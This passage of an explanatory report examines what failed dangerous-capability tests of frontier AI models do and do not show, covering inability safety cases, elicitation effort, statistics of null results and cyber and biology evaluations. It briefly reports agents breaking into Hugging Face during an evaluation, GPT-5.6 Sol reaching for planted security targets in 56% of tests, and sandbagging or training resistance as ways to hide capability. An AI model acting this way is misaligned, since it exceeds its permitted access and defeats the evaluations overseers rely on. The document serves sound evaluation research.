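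AISI measured that gain at 80% reliability, but a model can sometimes complete much longer tasks than it can complete reliably. Testers who are concerned about a model succeeding once in a hundred attempts should therefore measure the margin at that success rate. They should also allow for missing tools as well as token limits, since the lack of a debugger reduced GPT-4 Turbo's performance by far more than a factor of seven.

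### Ruling out other explanations

A null result is more convincing when further effort no longer raises the score, when the same procedure has found the capability in positive controls, and when fine-tuning on the task doesn't help. Failed fine-tuning is informative only if the training examples are good enough and, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, the model cannot resist the training.

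The training examples must also suit the model. A model might be best at hard physics problems when it writes a simulation, while the examples all derive exact answers by hand. Training on them would steer the model away from its better method, and a flat or lower score would be weak evidence of what it can do.

Testers have less to rule out if they specify the attacker. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No set of tests could support that claim. Goemans and colleagues use a narrower one, that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They think limited elicitation may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated, but that a capable attacker calls for the best elicitation available.

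### The inability argument, step by step

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* notes that developers implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template, which AISI wrote with Goemans and colleagues, makes that argument explicit. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly, and it lists "defeaters", the ways a claim could turn out to be false.

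The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state it in words rather than as a numerical threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate such a threshold reliably. They split attacks into conventional and novel. Developers can list scenarios for conventional attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits flaws in critical infrastructure. Developers need to test at least the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Outside experts can support the choice of scenarios, although governments keep some attack methods secret.

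This step assumes that what is easy for people is easy for models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists among its defeaters the possibility that a model may use strategies no human would. Such a model could fail the easiest scenario and succeed at a harder one.

Developers can't list novel attacks in advance, so the template addresses them with monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a way to take the model offline quickly. But harm might spread faster than the developer could respond, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

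The second step replaces each scenario with proxy tasks. For the non-expert, the tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Developers also need a score that matches the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, which they can set by testing people or by asking experts. A developer in a hurry to release could undermine the argument by choosing tasks its model does badly, so the template suggests outside validation.

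Human baselines can be unreliable too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that the comparison between model and people reversed on two of five tasks in the evidence it covers.

A proxy must also predict the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring that proxy tasks explain, for example, more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks that researchers did not use to fit the prediction. That would be a low bar for treating a failed test as evidence that a capability is absent. If a proxy explained exactly 25% of the variation in models' real ability, and both measures followed a bell curve, a model two standard deviations below average on the proxy would still have a 12% chance of being above average in real ability. If the proxy explained 81%, the chance would be about one in 50,000.

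In the third step, testers run the model on the proxy tasks and show that it stays below the threshold. They may run it alone, with human oversight or in an uplift study. They must also show that they elicited its abilities well enough for the attacker in question. For the most demanding scenarios, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no failures caused by the set-up and the gains are shrinking. Independent reviewers should then read the transcripts. A state might still have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software flaws, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough to allow for some error.

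The template includes no evidence for two of its assumptions. The first is that choosing good tasks and thresholds is enough to make the proxies adequate. The second is that ordinary under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways to miss a capability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that treating their claims as either supported or not is a further simplification, and suggest that developers attach probabilities to them.

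A long argument can be weak even when each of its claims is very likely to be true. If a case depends on eight independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, there is a 34% chance that at least one is false. A false claim doesn't make the model dangerous, but it may leave us with only the original 30% estimate that the model is capable. The overall chance that it is capable would then be about 10%. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, the figure is about 2.3%, still above the 1% allowed in the release decision with an *L* of 100.

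AISI considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but warns that confidence in it should decrease as results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests represent the real danger, whether a model could be unsafe while scoring below the threshold, and whether it is sandbagging. A developer whose model scores 10% against a threshold of 60% can be wrong about all of these by a fair amount without changing the conclusion, but at 55%, a small error in any of them could reverse it.

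In their review of Google DeepMind's case, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the relevant abilities on its developer's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They did not give numerical likelihood ratios because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

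*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which builds on the same case, goes further and says there is a strong argument for dropping the inability branch in favour of safeguards and control. It says many of its defeaters would defeat an inability argument on its own. Dropping the branch entirely may be difficult, because AISI expects arguments from safeguards to rely on some inability claims themselves. For example, a filter protects the public only if the model cannot get round it.

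### Easy tests run out

Failing an easy test is the most reassuring kind of failure, but models stop failing easy tests first. In the network exercise, a pass would raise the estimated chance that a model has the capability from 30% to only 46%, because half of the incapable models pass too. Once nearly every new model passes, a pass hardly changes the estimate. A developer who relied on the exercise would then have lost its best evidence of safety, and the passes would be only weak evidence of danger.

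Cyber testing has moved through several such stages. In April 2026, AISI recalled that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in one of AISI's test sets, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI then spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which it said "was solved the first time we used it" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

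If developers keep replacing each easy test with a slightly harder one, a dangerous model may pass every available test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too thin to justify delaying its release or paying for expensive security. Developers and governments could avoid this by agreeing on a result that would justify those measures, such as novices completing a realistic laboratory project from start to finish with a model's help, and building that much harder test before any model is likely to pass it.

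Making a test harder makes a failure less reassuring, as the ten failed network attacks showed, even though it makes a success more persuasive. If people treated the hard test as the only one that counted, they might also take no precautions until a model passed it. Testers therefore need tasks across the whole range of difficulty. The hardest task a model passes and the easiest one it fails together give a far better estimate of its ability than either result alone, and failing easy tasks is still strong evidence that a weak model lacks the capability.

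### Measuring how close the model came

Testers can also learn more from a single hard task by measuring how well the model does at each stage. Suppose an attack has eight stages, and testers start the model at each one ten times. If it completes each stage half the time, its chance of completing all eight is about 0.4%. Ten failed attempts at the whole attack would have shown only, at 95% confidence, that its success rate was below 26%.

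The estimate assumes that every successful attack passes through those stages and that the stages are independent. Errors in the estimated rates also multiply. If the true rate at each stage were 65%, which ten attempts can't distinguish from 50%, the chance of completing the attack would be 3.2%, eight times the estimate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how close each failed prompt came to producing a behaviour that can occur in a single response. The measure is the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without sampling millions of responses.

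Attackers will eventually send more prompts than testers did, and the best of 100,000 prompts is usually better than the best of 1,000. Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Using a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

−ln *Q(n)* = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest values in the test and extend the curve.

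Two models can both produce nothing harmful in a test of 1,000 prompts and still have very different forecast risks. Suppose that for the first model, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The formula predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will work 1.7% of the time, and an attacker who found that prompt and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of success. If the same thresholds for the second model are one in a trillion and one in 100 billion, the formula predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will work less than one time in a billion.

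Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast how well the best of up to 90,000 would work. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the best of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in which they forecast the best prompt, 72% were that close. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

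Across those settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities. Even so, testers should want a forecast well below the threshold before they treat it as reassuring.

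The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false when attackers adapt to the model's replies. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happened to score highest, and the researchers checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Most of the experiments tested whether a model was willing to give an answer it probably knew. A long cyberattack has no single answer whose probability testers can calculate, so for now they have to rely on records of partial progress.

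### Two failures compared

OpenAI had good evidence that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, fell below the High danger level in biology and cybersecurity. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges. The retrained models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High in either field.

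Fine-tuning with better resources than most attackers have still left gpt-oss below o3, and o3's higher scores showed that the tests could register more ability than gpt-oss had. The same reasoning should apply more strongly to the smaller gpt-oss-20b. However, this reasoning depends on o3 being below OpenAI's High capability threshold. If OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous ability in o3, a lower score than o3's would be weak evidence that gpt-oss lacked that ability.

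The other weakness is that OpenAI cannot recall the weights, so its negative result has to hold against every scaffold that people build later. OpenAI also had a reason to release the model that did not depend on the model lacking the capability. Another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

Claude Opus 4.6's failure to finish The Last Ones is much weaker evidence. It got halfway on average, so it had passed the easy prerequisites, and it was still completing steps when it reached the token limit. The ten failures suggest that Opus 4.6 would rarely finish with this scaffold and budget. They give little reason to think that a determined attacker would fail, because the attacker could use more tokens or take over at the step where the model got stuck. Mythos Preview's early failure on Cooling Tower gave almost no evidence about its ability with industrial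 systems, because the model never got past the ordinary IT sections.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had to take control of a research network without any login details. AISI had switched off their safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Because a real attacker might lack these advantages, the Astra models' successes are less alarming and Sol's failure would be more reassuring.

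Sol's failure also agrees with other evidence. OpenAI had rated Sol High rather than Critical, and Critical is the level for models that can attack many hardened real systems without human help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had not identified. But AISI noted that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. Sol's failure is therefore good evidence about what it can do alone in AISI's set-up, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with it.

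## What do developers and testing institutes claim from null results?

Few people read the transcripts behind a result like Sol's failure on Zero Energy; they read a sentence about it in a system card or an institute's report. That sentence usually says that the model "did not show" a capability, that it "does not cross" a threshold, or that the developer "cannot rule out" that it does.

A developer could choose among these wordings after the same runs. Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate, as it was for the criminal group in the earlier example, and a model fails all ten attempts. The developer could truthfully say that the model did not show the capability. It could also truthfully say that it cannot rule the capability out, because ten failures are far too few to exclude a 1% success rate. To say with 95% confidence that the model does not cross the threshold, the developer would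 need 299 straight failures.

| Wording | What the developer has to establish | If the developer tests less |
|---|---|---|
| "Did not show" | The runs failed | The claim is easier to make |
| "Does not cross the threshold" | The success rate is below the threshold for the actor in question | The claim loses its support |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence leaves room for the capability | The claim stays true |

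### What "did not show" and "does not cross" leave out

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains a good example of the first wording, although it concerns the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and put tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra tried in none.

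The announcement does not give the number of tests. If Astra had Sol's 56% rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in four tests would be less than 4%, so even a handful of tests without an attempt would show that Astra behaves better than Sol. Showing that Astra does this less than 1% of the time would take 299 tests without an attempt. Sol is in effect the positive control, since its attempts show that the test can detect the behaviour.

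Testing institutes tend to hedge more than developers. After testing an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR wrote that it was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic (quoted by thezvi). The early version was better at that research than the released one, so the difference would lead METR to overestimate the released model's ability, if anything. thezvi suspects from details in the report that METR did not get to run many tests.

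Developers set their own thresholds, so a finding that a model "does not cross the threshold" depends on where its developer set that threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* tracks a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), where Anthropic sets its thresholds. The description of the CB-2 threshold used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The revised version, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires that the model could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon.

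The new wording makes two of Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5 easier to reconcile. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model may also fall below a capability threshold because its developer kept the relevant material out of its training. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi gives this as part of the reason that model is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats than its general ability would suggest. The claim that it does not cross a threshold then holds only for attackers who can't add the missing training themselves, and someone who stole the weights could add it.

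### Why "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof

Under the ordinary rule, a developer adds safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous. A developer with weak tests will find no danger and so add no safeguards. If developers must instead add safeguards unless tests can rule out the danger, weak tests lead to more caution, and developers have a reason to test well. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test reverses the burden of proof in the same way.

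No test can rule out a capability completely, so "rule out" has to mean that the probability has fallen below some tolerated level. If wrongly releasing a model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying it, that level is about 1%. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 0.6, the model still has a 15% chance of being capable after a null result. A developer who has to rule out the capability will add safeguards at 15%, while one who waits until it is more likely than not will do nothing.

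Anthropic applied the stricter rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic's tests included trials in which participants planned how to acquire a weapon, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic was still "unable to rule out" uplift at the ASL-3 level, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which were stricter than those on any earlier Claude model.

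Later evidence did not settle whether the caution was necessary. That summer, the largest trial of its kind tested 153 novices in a laboratory and found no significant gain, but its results did not rule out a doubling. If Anthropic had waited for proof that models like Opus 4 gave dangerous help, it would still not have had that proof after the trial.

OpenAI had to make a similar decision about Astra and made it quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

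The decision restricted OpenAI's own work before any release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one with Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

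On September 1 the company said that it did. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for known flaws. Because OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, it built a second set from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on these while using far fewer tokens, and it found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

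These successes are strong evidence, as successes usually are. But the definition covers "many" systems, and the announcement describes two targets in the expert tests, so experts still had to judge that Astra's ability would carry over to others. A finding that a model is over a threshold can therefore rest on judgement too.

If OpenAI had waited for that finding, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under controls meant for a High one. We can't tell from one case how often a model turns out to have a capability that its developer "cannot rule out". The rule also has drawbacks, even when the model does have the capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

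Anthropic and OpenAI reversed the burden of proof, and began to say "cannot rule out", only when scores had risen far enough to worry them. OpenAI had rated Sol High "rather than Critical", and nothing in the August statement suggests that Sol had to pass a test that would have caught a Critical model. If a model scores badly because the testers elicited it badly, nobody gets worried and the stricter rule is never applied.

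When an estimate is close to a threshold, the conclusion can depend on the rule used to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. According to thezvi, the system card for Mythos 5.2 estimates the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and says Anthropic believes that internal use of the model does not produce a doubling. When Anthropic re-estimated the figure 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more.

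On these numbers, a speed-up below 2 is more likely than not, so the statement of belief is defensible. But to rule out a doubling with a 5% chance of error, a developer could allow only about five of the 100 estimates to reach 2. thezvi argues that Anthropic should therefore have treated the threshold as crossed. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company either observes or expects the acceleration.

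### How Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2

In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. In the summary, Anthropic justifies this on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of evaluations and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

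The comparison is reasonable, and it saves repeating every test in full. But any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to the judgement of Opus 5.5, just as OpenAI's judgement of gpt-oss depended on its judgement of o3. Anthropic gave no figures, but suppose it was 90% sure that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 and 95% sure that Opus 5.5 was no closer to it. If the two judgements are independent, the comparison supports only about 86% confidence that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2.

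Several modest increases in capability can also add up to a large one. In July, Anthropic had already judged Opus 5 partly by comparison, noting that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. In the exercise where teams write reports on set scenarios, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and, seven weeks later, 15 days for Mythos 5.2. Different teams or graders might explain part of the increase, but the verdict on CB-2 was the same both times. thezvi agrees with the verdict but doubts that this method would detect when a model does cross the threshold.

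The summary does not report a number of trials, a token budget or a positive control for the CB-2 judgement, but Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 give some idea of the effort. In a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, the model had a million tokens, a graphics processor and two hours of tool use, while human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The time limits may be comparable, but a test at a single budget does not show how much the model would improve with a larger one. On the hardest mathematics questions, models were still improving well beyond a million tokens.

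These conclusions depend mostly on expert judgement. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, graders found that the model, like earlier ones, cited papers of only superficial relevance and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. An automated test would have been unlikely to reveal this, and a model that can't tell a good idea from a trivial one is probably a poor substitute for an expert. But this weakness matters less if users can supply some of that judgement themselves.

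Only three experts gave feedback on how much Mythos 5.1 would help with chemical weapons. Even if all three had said it could not replace a specialist, and even if they were a random sample of such experts, up to 63% of their colleagues might disagree, at 95% confidence. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside testers, including METR and the company Frontier Design, saw Opus 5.5 before release. The card's summary cites external testing to support its conclusion about AI research, but not its conclusion about CB-2.

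### What the critics say is missing

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025. He concluded that the companies claimed their models lacked dangerous capabilities without explaining how the results supported this, especially in biology and cybersecurity. They seldom said what score would have worried them, and often left out how people scored on the same test. Some elicitation was poor, for instance because a model had no useful tools or only one attempt at each task. Outside evaluators had sometimes got better results. He also complained that companies changed or dropped their evaluation standards without explanation.

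Some of this has since changed. Developers now give some outside testers versions without safeguards, and OpenAI's account of Astra explains fairly clearly how the results led to the conclusion. But that was a positive finding, which is easier to support than a null result. In November 2026, thezvi was still asking what result would have changed Anthropic's mind about cyber operations as well as biology.

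Kaur's check was narrower and easier to repeat. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one reported outcome with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another. Without the denominator, a reader can't even apply the rule of three. The Claude 2 card, one of the nine, gives the number of harmful prompts but not the number of harmful responses.

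Kaur counted harm rates from red-teaming, which differ from capability scores, and has left the full audit for a separate publication. The result suggests a reporting habit but doesn't measure how well anyone tests for dangerous capabilities. Kaur also found that, in their wider efforts, METR, AISI and Anthropic do more to check whether results generalise beyond the particular test items than to make samples large enough or representative of real use.

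Developers face practical limits on what they can test and publish. A detailed account of how a model nearly helped to make a weapon could help somebody make one, and Anthropic's August risk report has a section on what the company redacts. Expert trials are slow. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one team in ten would succeed, a developer would need to see 29 independent teams all fail, and it may replace the model within weeks. Public benchmarks get into training data, so OpenAI had to build its own set of V8 flaws. For CB-2, there may be no model that can serve as a positive control.

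These limits justify running small tests, but they are a poor reason not to report how small the tests were. Reporting "five teams, none successful" tells an attacker nothing useful. Stein-Perlman similarly thinks that being open about results is easy, while running better evaluations is much more demanding.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to testing their riskiest models with elicitation that is at least state of the art, to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. The Code suggests methods such as more computing power at test time, better scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning. It also recommends that testers at least match what the relevant attackers could elicit, and that they give the model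 the kind of tools it will have in its expected use.

This standard is set relative to attackers, which is what makes a null result meaningful for misuse. But as the auditing game showed, a developer could meet it in good faith and still not know how sensitive its tests are. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a method is "state of the art" unless the developer publishes what it did.

### One null result, rewritten

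Kaur proposes that developers fill in a form, with 22 fields for each category of harm, before they use a null result from red-teaming in a safety case. The table below groups the fields, and its last column applies them to a published null result, Claude Opus 4.6's failure to finish The Last Ones.

| Group of fields | What the form asks for | Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and procedure | The harm that the test stands for, and how testers tried to elicit it | Taking over a simulated company network alone, in 32 steps |
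| Trials | Exact counts of trials and successes, with an adaptive campaign counted as one trial | 10 runs, 0 successes |
| Dependence | Responses per prompt, correlation and effective sample size | One task run ten times, so the count covers no other network |
| Upper bound | The exact 95% bound, and one that allows for correlation | 25.9% |
| Power | The smallest effect that matters, set in advance, and the chance of detecting it | 97% for a success rate of 30%, 10% for a rate of 1% |
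| Elicitation rates | The rate on a positive control (*q*), and the rate on an acceptable model (*f*) | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and a newer checkpoint in 6 of 10; *f* is probably close to zero |
| Weight of evidence | The likelihood ratio, and the ratio that the decision requires | 0.03 against a model with a 30% rate, 0.90 against one with a 1% rate |
| Coverage | How the test differs from real use, and results on reworded or new attacks | One simulated network |
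| Claim | The strongest claim that the design supports | A limit on the success rate in this set-up |

Kaur ranks the claims by how much testing they need. Suppose a developer runs 520 prompts and gets no harmful output. If it is worried about a harm rate of 1%, it may say that the odds of elevated risk have fallen at least tenfold, since that claim requires 458 prompts. If it is worried about a rate of 0.1%, even a twofold fall would require 1,386, so it may state only an upper bound on the harm rate. If the harm is probably too rare for any feasible test to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

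Kaur writes that laboratories already have everything the form requires. They do have the counts and the bounds, but *q* and *f* usually require extra runs on other models. The form also lacks a line for effort, which capability tests need because readers can't interpret Opus 4.6's failure without knowing the token budget.

The entry for *q* also needs care, because the main reason for counting Mythos Preview as capable of this task is that it succeeded in this set-up. Its successes therefore can't show how often the set-up misses a capable model. A better control would be a model that had taken over a similar network using someone else's scaffold.

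With the effort added and the sensitivity stated honestly, the null for Opus 4.6 might read as follows:

Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its 10 attempts at a 32-step network takeover, averaging 16 steps. It worked without human help in AISI's scaffold, with up to 100 million tokens per run. At 95% confidence, its success rate in this set-up is below 26%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would probably also fail all ten runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, so the set-up can record a success, but how reliably it would do so for other capable models is unknown. Opus 4.6 was still gaining steps when its tokens ran out, so the result does not show that it would fail with more tokens or with a skilled person helping it.
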